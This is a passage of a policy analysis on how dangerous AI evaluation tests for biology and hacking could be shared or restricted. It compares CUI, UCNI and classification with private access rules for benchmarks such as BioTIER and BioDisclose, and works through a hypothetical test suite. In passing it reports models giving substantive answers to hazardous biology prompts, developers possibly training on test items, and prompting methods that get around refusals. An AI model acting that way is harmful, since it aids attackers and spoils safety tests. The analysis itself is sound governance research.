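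The government could publish the rules for choosing trusted partners without naming the partners. A rural hospital or a power company could then find out whether it qualified, and outsiders could check whether officials were favouring particular firms. The names are more sensitive. The government says it derived them from developers' confidential customer lists, and an attacker could use them to work out which organisations lacked early access to the best defensive tools. A middle tier suits the names well. If they came from confidential customer lists, they could probably be CUI under General Proprietary Business Information, and Exemption 4 might protect them from FOIA without their being classified.

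A transcript in which a model breaks into a real system contains a working attack, so it needs at least as much protection as the task. When a model is released, the government could publish the decision that the model is covered, because that decision doesn't include an attack. Attackers would learn that the model is good at hacking, but they could find that out by using it.

Developers need more than the decision, because they can't make a model safer without knowing what it did. The National Nuclear Security Administration solved a similar problem by giving Anthropic a list of warning signs. The NSA could write a comparable summary for each model it tests, describing the kinds of attack that worked and the safeguards that failed but omitting the details of the target. The order already lets agencies share assessments "as appropriate", so this would not require a new one.

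## Access rules that evaluators have written for themselves

CUI and UCNI rarely cover a test written without the government, so its authors have to decide who may see it. Since 2024, several groups that test AI models on dangerous biology have set their own access rules. They needed no statute or Registry category to do so, and their rules differ a good deal.

### Removing the worst and publishing the rest

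The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), from 2024, is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone attack people or computers. According to Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), academics and technical consultants developed it and filtered out the most sensitive information before releasing it. The public version includes 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry, which anyone can use without applying for access or agreeing to conditions.

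The evaluators couldn't recall a question after publishing it, so they had to judge each one correctly the first time. The filtering also changed what the test measures. A high score shows that a model can answer questions about much of the science around a weapon, but not whether it can answer questions about the parts the evaluators removed.

WMDP has also become too easy. Human experts who worked for up to a week without outside resources scored 60.5 percent on the biology questions. When the Shanghai lab tested 18 models in 2025, the weakest scored about 72 percent. A high score may not mean that a model is much help to people. The lab cites earlier studies in which a range of models gave people no significant help beyond what they could find online, although GPT-4 could already answer 60 to 75 percent of the WMDP questions.

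### Lending a test to chosen groups

The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) comes from the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Its questions are about fixing virology experiments that have gone wrong, and OpenAI's o3 outperformed most experts on the test. Its owners keep the questions private and share them selectively.

Meta has run the test's 101 text-only questions on its coding model. Scale AI used the test in a study with SecureBio of how much AI helps novices (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). The Shanghai lab lists its lack of access to the test among the limitations of its findings, but doesn't say whether it asked for it. It relied on WMDP and other public tests, and couldn't rule out that most of its 18 models had crossed its early-warning line for biological and chemical risks.

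Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* sorts tests into three classes and puts the Virology Capabilities Test in the middle one, which is for private tests of dual-use abilities. The private high-risk class includes another SecureBio test, on human pathogens that biosecurity experts consider a high priority, and two tests that Meta developed with outside experts. For one of Meta's tests, the experts chose 15 low-risk organisms that resemble dangerous ones and wrote 60 protocols for obtaining them, producing them and scaling up production. Meta drew 400 multiple-choice questions from these protocols. If the test leaked, readers would get instructions for fairly harmless organisms, but the organisms' resemblance to dangerous ones could make the test useful to an attacker as well as to Meta.

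Meta publishes scores for all three classes and describes how it built its own tests. But the classes are based on a test's content and don't determine who may read it. Two companies could both call a test "private high-risk" while one lends it to universities and the other keeps it from most of its own staff.

### Three levels of hazard

SecureBio went further in July 2026 with BioTIER, a test of whether models refuse dangerous questions. Experts wrote 542 prompts and sorted them into three sets (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, *BioTIER*, 2026).

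The 249 prompts in the Catastrophe Avoidance set cover a narrow range of the most dangerous subjects. Marshall and colleagues want models to refuse these for everyone except biosecurity researchers who have passed in-depth vetting and need to measure what a model can still do with safeguards in place. The Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) set has 149 prompts on more general methods. Models could answer these for verified scientists whose institutions oversee their work. The remaining 144 prompts, called Related Biology, are harmless, and models should answer them for anyone.

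These levels determine who should get a model's answers. SecureBio has a simpler rule for the test itself. Organisations with a track record in AI safety research can request the test. The rule seems to cover all three sets, including the harmless one, presumably because a model could be trained on those prompts too. The paper prints three examples from each set.

BioTIER is probably safer to share than the Virology Capabilities Test because it needs no answer key. Three small AI models vote on whether a response contains what the user asked for, not on whether it is correct. Most of the danger is therefore in the transcripts of models' responses. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave substantive answers to 379 of the 398 prompts in the two more hazardous sets, and any accurate answers could be more useful to an attacker than the prompts.

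The results can also be sensitive. SecureBio tested 52 models, and most answered every prompt on one subject in the top set. Marshall and colleagues call the subject only "CA-1" because naming it would show attackers what to ask about.

SecureBio also tags the prompts that concern select agents. Only 82 of the 249 prompts in the top set have this tag. If the National Archives created a CUI category under the select agent law, the category could miss two thirds of the prompts that SecureBio considers most dangerous. SecureBio chose which prompts to tag, but the gap is too large to be explained by a few disputed cases.

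### Releasing one test in pieces

In *BioDisclose*, also from July 2026, Zhu, Liu and Gu measure how much detail models reveal when a user disguises a harmful biomedical request. They plan to publish the 24 scenarios with the sensitive details removed, along with redacted templates, the grading rules, the code and the overall results. They will keep the full high-risk prompts and the most dangerous responses out of public repositories.

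To get the restricted material from Zhu and colleagues, a researcher must explain the purpose of the research, the intended use and how the data will be handled, and give any relevant institutional affiliation. They may provide only the part that the research requires. Approved users should promise not to pass the material on, use it to make a model more capable or reproduce sensitive content in public.

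They also sort the models' responses by how much they reveal. They tested five models on 480 prompts each, for a total of 2,400 responses. The shares below follow from their published rates:

| Level | What the response contains | Share of responses | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A refusal or safe redirection | 59% | Generally yes, after routine screening |
| 1 | General concepts | 5% | Generally yes, after routine screening |
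| 2 | Relevant details or some of the steps | 34% | May need redaction |
| 3 | A coherent procedure from start to finish | 2% | Withheld from the public |

Zhu and colleagues can remove the prompt from a transcript and release the refusal, which is much more precise than using a single label for the whole file. Under CUI, the refusal stays controlled if the transcript repeats a controlled question.

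People still have to help sort the responses. Zhu and colleagues checked their automated grader against human judgements of 250 responses, and the grader missed about 9 percent of the responses that people had placed at level 2 or 3. If they relied on the grader alone, they would publish some detailed answers as harmless.

### Shared conventions

The closest thing to a common rule is *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), a brief on biological safety tests from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. It recommends that developers publish basic information such as the research question, share detailed methods and full threat models (accounts of who might cause harm and how) only with trusted experts, and keep private datasets and specific model weaknesses to themselves.

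The Frontier Model Forum calls this preliminary thinking among its members, and the tiers allow exceptions. For example, developers should normally publish their main findings, but one that confirms a specific new biological threat may be too sensitive to publish. A developer therefore can't always choose the tier before running the test. SecureBio's decision to hide the name of CA-1 fits the advice on model weaknesses. SecureBio is also willing to lend out its tests, which is less strict than the advice on private datasets, although that advice covers what developers report and SecureBio isn't a developer.

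Computer security teams have a simpler convention called the Traffic Light Protocol, which the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams maintains. The sender puts one of these labels on a document:

| Label | Who may see the document |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
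| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

Anyone who wants to share a document more widely has to ask the sender. BioTIER's access terms leave open whether an organisation that receives the test may pass it to a partner, and this rule would answer that question. Evaluators would also need permission to send a question marked AMBER+STRICT to a commercial model, because the host is another organisation.

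The colours don't help anyone decide what is dangerous. An overcautious sender could mark a harmless test RED, and the recipient would have no definition of danger to cite in response. Neither BioTIER's nor BioDisclose's access terms use the colours.

Evaluators could also give different people access to different levels of hazardous information, as Marshall and colleagues propose for models' answers. They concede that this is hard in practice because scientists may share passwords, institutions vary in how well they supervise staff, and an identity check doesn't reveal what someone intends to do. The owner of a restricted test would face the same problems.

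### How the private rules compare with CUI and UCNI

BioTIER and BioDisclose have the clearest private access terms, so they make the best comparison with the government schemes:

| | CUI | UCNI | BioTIER | BioDisclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Government information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy protects | Government information that meets five criteria, including a finding of significant harm | The test and its data, apart from published examples and results | Material whose misuse risk outweighs its value to researchers |
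| Decider | Any authorised holder | The Secretary of Energy, then trained reviewers | SecureBio | Not named, presumably the authors |
| Access test | Lawful government purpose | Need to know, plus eligibility | Track record in AI safety research and a reasonable request | Stated purpose, data plan and affiliation |
| Security standard | Federal standards, or NIST SP 800-171 for contractors | Its own storage and computer rules | None stated | The applicant's own plan |
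| End date | A date or event, where feasible | None, until an official removes the marking | None stated | None stated |
| Penalty | Staff discipline, contract remedies and any penalty in the underlying law | Civil penalty up to $337,966, or prison for wilful violations | None stated | None stated |

Of the four definitions, only BioDisclose's explicitly weighs the benefit of releasing an item against the harm. Zhu and colleagues can release a moderately risky prompt if other scientists need it to check the results, whereas a UCNI reviewer has to control any document that matches the guidance, however much researchers could learn from it. But two careful people could easily weigh the same prompt differently, and there is no written guidance to settle the disagreement.

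Private owners can also act much faster. The detailed CUI rules and the first UCNI rule each took years, whereas SecureBio and BioDisclose set out their access terms in the papers that introduced the tests. Their rules cover material the government never owned, as well as tests written abroad. Zhu, Liu and Gu, who wrote BioDisclose, work at institutions in China, so neither American scheme would normally apply to it.

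Applicants have fewer rights under the private rules. Someone who applies for limited access to UCNI must get a reply within 30 days, while BioTIER's terms include no deadline for a reply and no appeal. The terms also favour established organisations, since a new group may need access to tests like BioTIER to build the track record SecureBio wants.

Several AI firms and philanthropic funders helped pay to develop BioTIER. Marshall and colleagues state that funders had no role in choosing the prompts or analysing the results. Still, the owner, a nonprofit that depends partly on AI firms for money, may find it awkward to refuse one of them access.

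### What the promises are worth

A user who breaks a promise to Zhu and colleagues would probably lose access and might be sued for breach of contract. A court would usually award damages for the owner's loss, which could be small for a test that nobody sells. As with a CUI agreement, the promise wouldn't bind a stranger who found a leaked file.

Without a common security standard, protection depends on the recipient. One laboratory might keep BioTIER on a server that meets SP 800-171, while another keeps it in a shared folder that former interns can still open. BioDisclose at least requires applicants to write a plan, but its policy sets no minimum standard for it.

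Owners also spread the questions whenever they run a test. SecureBio put each of its 542 prompts to 52 models ten times, about 282,000 requests in all. Some of the models are open-weight, so SecureBio could have run them on its own computers, but many are available only through their developers. It then used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to grade most of the answers. BioTIER's access terms apply to organisations that ask for a copy, but several large developers have probably received every prompt through this testing and grading.

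Zhang and colleagues had to show restricted questions to people as well. Ten participants without science backgrounds worked on written questions from sources including the Virology Capabilities Test and the human pathogen test. They received each question as a PDF and took notes in Google Docs. They could consult several commercial models on some questions and search the web on the rest. The CUI rules would have made most of this difficult.

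The team gave the tests code names and kept the restricted answer keys from the authors who collected data from participants. Prioritizing the answers is reasonable, because in a troubleshooting test the correct answer is usually more dangerous than the question.

Some participants found test questions online, but these came from two public tests, Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench. The team stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early and asked participants not to look at the LAB-Bench answers. Restricting a test should make this problem less common, but the owner may not find out if the test leaks.

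To detect some leaks, SecureBio withholds a set of prompts from users. If a model refuses the shared prompts much more often than the withheld ones, its developer has probably trained it on the test. Meta builds its private hacking tests from 12 templates, each of which can produce many versions of a challenge with different memory layouts, so it can replace a leaked version with little effort. Neither method would detect a person who copied a dangerous answer.

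### Checking results without the test

Restricting a test makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, access to AI models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent, a result that could influence how governments regulate models. Only two of the eight task sets were public. On one of the others, a long virology exercise, the team accidentally left out a required part of the instructions for human participants. The team disclosed the error, which an outsider without access to the instructions could not have noticed.

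Even the owner of a test may not get the same result twice. On 2 July 2026 SecureBio retested four leading models with the prompts and grading it had used in its first tests, most of which it ran in April and May. The table shows how often they refused prompts from the two more hazardous sets:

| Model | First test | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
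| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |

SecureBio could tell that the models' behaviour had changed because it had kept the test the same. For Gemini, it traced the improvement to new safeguards that blocked requests before the model answered. A critic who wrote a similar test and got a different score wouldn't know whether the questions, the grading or the model caused the difference. SecureBio posts the scores in a public tracker, so outsiders can follow the changes but can't check them.

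Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers give outside evaluators stable access to a particular version of a model, even after newer versions replace it, so that others can repeat a test. This would remove one cause of conflicting results, but outsiders would still need the test questions.

Charnock and colleagues also describe safeguards that other industries use when outsiders inspect confidential material, such as supervised reading rooms and logs of which files each visitor opened. They suggest these for developers' secrets, but a test's owner could use them too. A visiting virologist could then look for errors in an answer key without taking a copy home. Repeating the whole test would also require a way to put the questions to a model, which the owner could provide on its own computers.

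## The argument that research should be either open or classified

Hardly anyone objects on principle when a company or nonprofit keeps its own answer key private, but government limits on unclassified research are more controversial. Since at least the 1980s, many scientists have argued that the government should classify the few findings that are truly dangerous and leave the rest unrestricted. Milder controls are easier to impose than classification, so they tend to spread. They can drive researchers away from a subject, leaving fewer people to find mistakes, while a determined foreign government may get the information elsewhere.

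### The "gray area" of 1982

In the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was collecting military technology from university campuses. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, sponsored a study by a National Academies panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the panel's report, is usually called the Corson report.

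The panel concluded that the Soviet Union was obtaining a damaging amount of Western technology, but nobody showed it a documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused a critical loss. It was confident that equipment sales, spying and illegal trade had done more harm. It recommended "security by accomplishment", meaning that the United States should protect itself by inventing things faster than its rivals. Openness helps it do this. In the early 1950s, for example, the free sharing of information about transistors greatly helped the American electronics and computer industries.

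The panel still accepted that a few "gray areas", most visibly part of microelectronics, might need controls short of classification. It would allow restrictions on university research only if the research involved a technology that met all four of these criteria:

- The technology is advancing quickly, and new science soon finds practical uses.
- It has identifiable direct military applications, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
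- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant near-term military advantage.
- The United States is the only source of information about it, or any other possible sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Research on monoclonal antibodies, which are laboratory-made proteins used in medicine, failed the test because the panel saw no way it could produce a significant military advance, even though the field was moving quickly. Aerodynamic design had obvious military value, but it failed too, because the science was mature and changed slowly.

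Even when research met all four criteria, the National Academies panel would accept only two restrictions, both set out in a written agreement. The government could bar citizens of named countries from working directly on the project, but not from university buildings or courses. It could also ask to see certain manuscripts when researchers sent them to a publisher. It would then have 60 days to seek changes but could not order them. The panel also wanted the government to keep a regular count of these restrictions, which would make it harder for the gray area to grow unnoticed.

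### AI test questions under the four criteria

The criteria were written for technologies, but they can be applied to the contents of an answer key if "the Soviet Union" becomes any rival state:

| Criterion | Production protocol for a dangerous virus | Exploit for an unpatched flaw in common software |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-moving, with a short path to use | Probably met | Met |
| Military use, or a dual-use production technique | Met | Met |
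| Significant near-term military advantage for a rival state | Doubtful, since a state with good laboratories may learn little | Possibly met, until users install a fix |
| No source outside secure control | Usually not met, since biologists in many countries could write it | Met only until someone else finds the flaw |

A private exam on bread baking fails at the second criterion, however badly its owner wants to keep it out of training data.

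The exploit comes closer to qualifying than the virus protocol, although a leaked protocol could do far more harm. This is because the panel was worried about a rival superpower, while much of the concern about AI tests is about novices. A step that a state's weapons scientists already know could be the one a novice is missing. To cover the protocol, an agency would have to ask whether it would help any plausible attacker and whether that attacker could easily find it elsewhere.

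The panel also distinguished scientific results from know-how, the practical "recipe" needed to make much use of the science. It thought know-how was sometimes as important to protect as weapons systems, but that people rarely pass it on effectively in writing, so a foreign visitor would need to work in the laboratory for a long time to learn it. This point is less reassuring for the Virology Capabilities Test, which puts this kind of know-how in writing. But restricting access to the answer key achieves less if a public model can already answer the questions.

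### A directive with no gray area

President Reagan responded to the Corson report in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive cites the report but leaves out the gray area. The Reagan administration didn't try to introduce gray-area controls, according to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017).

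The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. It distinguishes this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production, whose results are ordinarily restricted for commercial or security reasons.

Under the directive, the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control of federally funded fundamental research at a college, university or laboratory, the government must classify it. The government may not impose any other restrictions, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". Agencies must consider whether classification is appropriate before they award a grant or contract, so that researchers don't discover the restriction after doing the work.

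*Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, welcomed the directive but warned that it and its cover memorandum contained a loophole. The exception for statutes is large because it lets Congress create a middle tier whenever it likes, as it did in section 148, the law behind UCNI.

CUI is harder to reconcile with the directive, because a CUI category can be based on a regulation or a government-wide policy instead of a statute. If the White House used such a policy to create a category for dangerous biology, applying it to federally funded fundamental research would seem to contradict the directive. The President could change the directive at the same time, but agencies would still have to deal with the federal purchasing rules, which incorporate much of the directive's wording.

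The directive still seems to be in effect. Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, reaffirmed it in November 2001, after the September 11 attacks. The Federation of American Scientists reported that in 2010 Ashton Carter, a senior Defense Department official, told the department that classification was "the only appropriate mechanism" for controlling fundamental research when national security required it. In March 2024 the advisory group JASON judged that the principles behind the directive remained valid.

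### JASON's objections to CUI

JASON is an independent group of scientists who advise the US government. In 2019 NSF asked it whether some fundamental research needed more control, mainly because of concern about Chinese influence on American universities. In *Fundamental Research Security* (2019), JASON concluded that CUI was suited to things like medical and student records but "ill-suited" to fundamental research. JASON said "confusion reigns" over many of the categories, and advised NSF to discourage new ones that would put barriers around areas of research.

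JASON mainly argued that nobody can draw a sensible boundary around a whole field. Artificial intelligence, for example, is used across biology, chemistry, physics and engineering. Officials also can't predict which results will matter. A new CUI category would therefore work only if broad areas of research were "born controlled", meaning restricted until a reviewer released them. JASON preferred "high walls" (classification) around narrowly defined areas.

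JASON's *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024) called CUI "a rather blunt and ineffective tool" for research security in general. It reported that some universities intended to refuse money that came with CUI controls. It also gave an example of how early secrecy can keep research from producing unexpected benefits. Scientists once hoped to make invisibility cloaks from specially structured materials, which would have had obvious military uses. Large cloaks proved unfeasible, but the methods helped engineers build better antennas for 5G phones. If the government had made the research secret at the start, it might have kept funding the cloaks and never obtained the antennas.

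JASON estimated that security could roughly double the cost of a research programme with a budget of $1 million to $3 million a year. The estimate draws on the University of Oklahoma's spending on a $2 million building for CUI experiments, a $7 million office building secure enough for classified work, and four security staff. It is probably too high for AI tests, because a few virologists writing questions need neither building.

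The argument about boundaries is also weaker for AI tests than for research fields. It would be a good reason to reject a CUI category called "AI evaluation", which would cover every test, including the bread exam. But a folder of working weapons protocols is a specific set of documents, and an expert can say what is in it. In 2024 JASON itself recommended judging sensitivity project by project, and accepted that CUI controls might suit some particularly high-risk research.

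### The bird flu papers

The best-known attempt in biology to find a middle way concerned H5N1, a strain of bird flu. It rarely infects people, but by February 2013 the World Health Organization had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths. Nearly all known patients caught it from poultry. In 2011 two teams with US government funding, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for people. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

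The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both papers. Board members Berns and Casadevall, writing with others in *Science* (2012), said the board had found the potential risk of public harm to be "of unusually high magnitude". The board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The Department of Health and Human Services agreed but had no power over the journals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*.

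The government promised to find a secure way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them. The two journals agreed in principle to redact the papers if it did, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. No such system existed. John Steinbruner, a security scholar at the University of Maryland, had seen the need for one about five years earlier while studying a similar scenario, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*.

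Building a system for restricting access to the results in a few months proved too difficult. In February 2012 a WHO panel found that international agreements and national laws would complicate it. One agreement links access to flu samples with sharing the benefits of research on them, so countries that supplied samples might have stopped if others withheld the results. Philip Campbell of *Nature* later listed some of the practical problems, as the National Academies reported in 2017. They included who would hold the data, who would decide who could see it, and how a university or public health laboratory would keep it confidential. A federal agency that held the details might also have had to release them on request under FOIA.

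Kawaoka and Fouchier then revised their papers and presented more data, and in March 2012 the board changed its mind. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some clarifications. The majority now thought the mutations did not appear to make a virus both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also thought the findings could help health officials watch for similar changes in nature. The minority believed Fouchier's paper could still enable misuse in the near term, and doubted that existing surveillance was good enough to benefit from it. The government accepted the board's advice on 20 April, and both journals published the papers.

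Opponents of a middle tier can cite the case because restricted sharing failed even though both journals were willing to try it. They can also point out that the majority of the board later considered its first judgement too pessimistic, and that discussion with a wider group of experts helped correct it.

Supporters of a middle tier draw the opposite lesson. The government had no system ready for sharing the details selectively, so the practical choice was to publish them or keep them from everyone, including health officials who might need them. Even the six dissenters agreed with the majority that the government needed such a system. One of them, Michael Osterholm, complained that the board had "just kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript", according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*.

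The case is stronger evidence against improvising a middle tier than against having one. It can't settle the argument, though. The board reversed its recommendation partly because of new evidence about the viruses, and nobody knows what it would have recommended if a secure system had existed.

Part of the problem was that the National Institutes of Health, which had funded both teams, learned how sensitive the results were only when the authors submitted their papers. Under a new policy in March 2012, agencies had to look for such projects earlier. The institutes reviewed 785 projects that used the listed pathogens and toxins, and designated only 10 as research of concern. That suggests a gray area can stay small, although speakers at the National Academies meetings complained that the policy's lists covered some harmless work and missed some dangerous work.

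AI evaluators are in a better position than the flu researchers were, because someone testing whether a model can help make a weapon knows from the start that the answers may be dangerous. The evaluator and the funder can agree on who will see the answers before anyone writes a question. Model transcripts are less predictable, but the evaluator at least knows to check them.

### Is writing a dangerous test fundamental research?

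A federally funded university team is doing fundamental research, as the directive defines it, if it studies how well models troubleshoot virology experiments and plans to publish its methods and scores. A company's private test is proprietary, and the directive wouldn't cover it anyway without federal funding. A test that an agency orders for its own use and doesn't plan to publish also fits the definition poorly.

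Even in the university's project, it is harder to say whether a dangerous answer key counts as fundamental research. The definition depends on what researchers ordinarily publish, and the owners of the most hazardous biology tests ordinarily withhold the questions or share them only with selected groups. One could therefore treat the paper and scores as fundamental research, but not the answer key. A government lawyer might find that reading convenient, but it is somewhat circular, because any material would lose its protection as fundamental research once enough people stopped publishing it.

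Export law exempts fundamental research, but the Congressional Research Service warned in 2013 that research loses the exemption if the government requires a national security review before publication. Even the Corson panel's 60-day review could therefore bring a virology test under export controls. If the test contained controlled technology, the university might need a licence to show it to a foreign student in the same office.

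JASON suggested some precautions that researchers could take without losing the exemption, including training, locked laboratories and computer security standards. NSF could require a university to keep its answer key on a secure server without limiting what its researchers publish. That would help protect the key from thieves, but it wouldn't stop a researcher from posting it.

### What outside checkers would lose

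Campbell objected that redacting papers disables peer review and later research. Controlling an AI test could do the same, and a mistake in the test could itself be dangerous. Suppose the answer key wrongly lists a step in a protocol as one that will fail. A model that correctly explains how to make the step work would lose marks and look safer than it is, and its developer might release it with weaker safeguards. A virologist who could read the key might notice the error in minutes.

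If the test's key were CUI, a critic would need a lawful government purpose to read it. An agency could recognise independent review as such a purpose, but might be slow to do so for someone who thinks its test is bad. Foreign experts might need export licences, and universities that refuse CUI would be left out.

A middle tier would limit peer review less here than in most sciences, because the owners of dangerous tests already keep outsiders from reading them freely. Some checks also don't require the dangerous parts. A statistician can tell from scores, with the answers removed, whether a test has too few questions or whether two graders disagree too often. For the answers themselves, the realistic alternative to a middle tier may be classification, which would exclude every virologist without a clearance. The value of peer review is therefore a good reason to publish whatever is safe,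 but it gives little support for classifying the rest.

### What happens without a middle tier

Defenders of a middle tier say that officials who can only classify or release material will sometimes classify too much, as they may have done with parts of the 2026 cyber benchmark. They say other officials will release material they would rather have shared with only a few hundred people. Researchers face a similar choice if journals won't limit who can read sensitive findings. *Nature* decided in 2012 that, as a general policy, it would not redact key findings or send them only to selected readers. In 2015 and 2016 it sought technical assessments of six papers that raised security concerns and rejected none of them on security grounds.

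Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan and David Relman of Stanford told the National Academies that some biology still falls in the Corson report's gray area and might need restrictions, including voluntary ones. Other participants replied that the government should put more effort into defences than into secrecy, because other countries now fund and publish such work. Defences would also help against an attacker who gets the information from a model.

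Officials have often mismarked documents under the existing tier, so critics have good reason to doubt that a new one would stay narrow. But evaluators already withhold dangerous answers under their own rules, and the 1985 directive does not stop them because it limits what the government can impose on researchers. Without official controls, those answers would still be withheld, and each owner would decide who may check them.

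Imperiale also suggested temporarily slowing access to dangerous information instead of blocking it permanently. This could work well for a prompting method that gets around a model's refusals. The evaluator could tell the developer at once and publish 60 days later, by which time the developer may have blocked the method. A delay would do much less to reduce the danger of a virus protocol.

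## Sorting one test suite under the two schemes

A small testing company has a suite of 100 questions for AI models, with an answer key and a file of scores. The company, the suite and all the numbers of questions are invented, but the rules are real. The questions come from three sources:

- A Department of Energy laboratory wrote 20 under a CRADA with the company. Twelve are about security at nuclear facilities, and eight draw on weapons information that the laboratory believes the department has declassified.
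- A civilian agency wrote ten hacking tasks and shared them under a written agreement. All ten use one unpatched flaw in software on the agency's own network.
- The company wrote the other 70 with its own money. Thirty ask why a virology experiment has failed. The remaining 40 are ordinary chemistry questions, which the company keeps private so that models can't train on them.

### The questions

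Nine of the facility questions are about where the guards and alarms are weakest at a government plant that assembles nuclear weapons, and the answers come from the plant's unpublished security plan. The written guidance lists such weaknesses, so a Reviewing Official marks all nine as UCNI. The company's staff can read the ones they need for their work because the CRADA makes them eligible for routine access.

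The other three facility questions are about a government store for radioactive waste. They fail the UCNI tests, even if the answers would help a saboteur, because storing nuclear material doesn't count as using it. Another CUI category, Nuclear Security-Related Information, probably covers them. The National Archives' page on the category gives the exact location and quantities of radioactive material as an example. The category excludes anything that qualifies as classified or as Safeguards Information, so the laboratory has to rule out both.

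Five of the eight weapons questions match the UCNI guidance. Under that guidance, the subject of two others is no longer UCNI, and the laboratory publishes those two as samples. The last question contains a detail that its author wrongly thought the department had declassified. That detail makes the question Restricted Data, so the laboratory has to remove it from the suite.

The ten hacking tasks are CUI in the category Information Systems Vulnerability Information. The company's engineers may work on them because the agreement gives them a lawful government purpose. The agency sets the controls to end 90 days after the software's vendor publishes a fix.

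If the flaw affected a more sensitive network, the tasks might have to be classified. The Department of Homeland Security has a separate CUI category for its own systems, with the same name as the National Archives' *Information Systems Vulnerability Information* category but with "Homeland" added. Under that category's description, information on national security systems that is eligible for classification "will be classified as appropriate".

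Neither scheme covers the company's own 70 questions, which it lends to other evaluators under contracts that forbid passing them on. Four of the virology questions contain production know-how that export law controls, so the company may need a licence to show those four to foreign nationals.

### The answer key and the scores

Each answer needs at least as much protection as its question, but the company shouldn't keep all 100 answers in one file. The Restricted Data answer would make the whole file classified, and the company's chemists could no longer open it without clearances. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, agencies should avoid putting Restricted Data and CUI in the same document where possible.

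Even without that answer, a combined file would be confusing. Anyone who marks the CUI portions of a document individually must also mark the uncontrolled portions. The company's 30 virology answers would then carry an "uncontrolled" marking, which a reader could easily mistake for permission to share them. Separate files for each owner and type of control would avoid this.

The company tests three named models on the 99 unclassified questions and records how many each gets right. The scores contain no security plans, exploits or protocols, so they would not meet the UCNI harm test. No CUI category obviously covers them either, and the company publishes the totals. It might have more reason to withhold the results by subject, because an attacker learns little from a total of 71 out of 99 but could use a score of ten out of ten on the hacking tasks to choose a model.

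| Content | Items | Government information? | CUI category | Passes the UCNI tests? | Who may see it | What ends control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons plant security | 9 | Yes | UCNI | Yes | Eligible people who need to know | An official's decision |
| Waste store security | 3 | Yes | Probably Nuclear Security-Related Information | No | People with a lawful government purpose | A date, an event or the agency's decision |
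| Declassified weapons information that is still sensitive | 5 | Yes | UCNI | Yes | Eligible people who need to know | An official's decision |
| Weapons information that is no longer sensitive | 2 | Yes | None | No | Anyone | Already uncontrolled |
| Weapons detail never declassified | 1 | Yes | None, because it is classified | No | Cleared people who need to know | Declassification by the Department of Energy |
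| Hacking tasks | 10 | Yes | Information Systems Vulnerability Information | No | People with a lawful government purpose | 90 days after a fix |
| Virology troubleshooting | 30 | No | None | No | Whoever the company chooses, within export law | The company's decision |
| Held-out chemistry | 40 | No | None | No | Whoever the company chooses | The company's decision |
| Answer key | 100 answers | Same as the question | Same as the question | Same as the question | Same as the question | Same as the question |
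| Total scores | 3 models | Partly | Probably none | No | Anyone | Already uncontrolled |

In total, one question is classified, 27 are controlled, 70 are privately restricted and two are public. Of the 27 controlled questions, 14 are UCNI and 13 fall under other CUI categories.

These totals reflect who wrote the questions more than how dangerous the questions are. A virology answer that supplies a missing step could do more harm than the location of a waste container, but the government controls only the location. The company treats the virology answer much like a chemistry question that would be safe to print in a textbook.

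### Changing one fact at a time

Each row below changes one fact about the original suite. "Unlabelled" questions are government information that an agency keeps unpublished even though no CUI category covers it.

| Change | Classified | Controlled | Privately restricted | Unlabelled | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 27 | 70 | 0 | 2 |
| An agency orders the whole suite under a contract | 1 | 31 | 0 | 66 | 2 |
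| The vendor fixes the flaw, and the agency releases the tasks | 1 | 17 | 70 | 0 | 12 |
| A foreign evaluator joins | 1 | 27 | 70 | 0 | 2 |
| The questions leak | 1 | 27 | 30 | 0 | 42 |

If an agency had ordered all 100 questions under a federal contract, the company's 70 would be government information. The four virology questions with export-controlled know-how would become CUI. The other 66 would fit no category in the CUI Registry, and the agency would need a FOIA exemption to refuse a request for them. Government ownership could therefore make the dangerous virology answers easier for the public to obtain.

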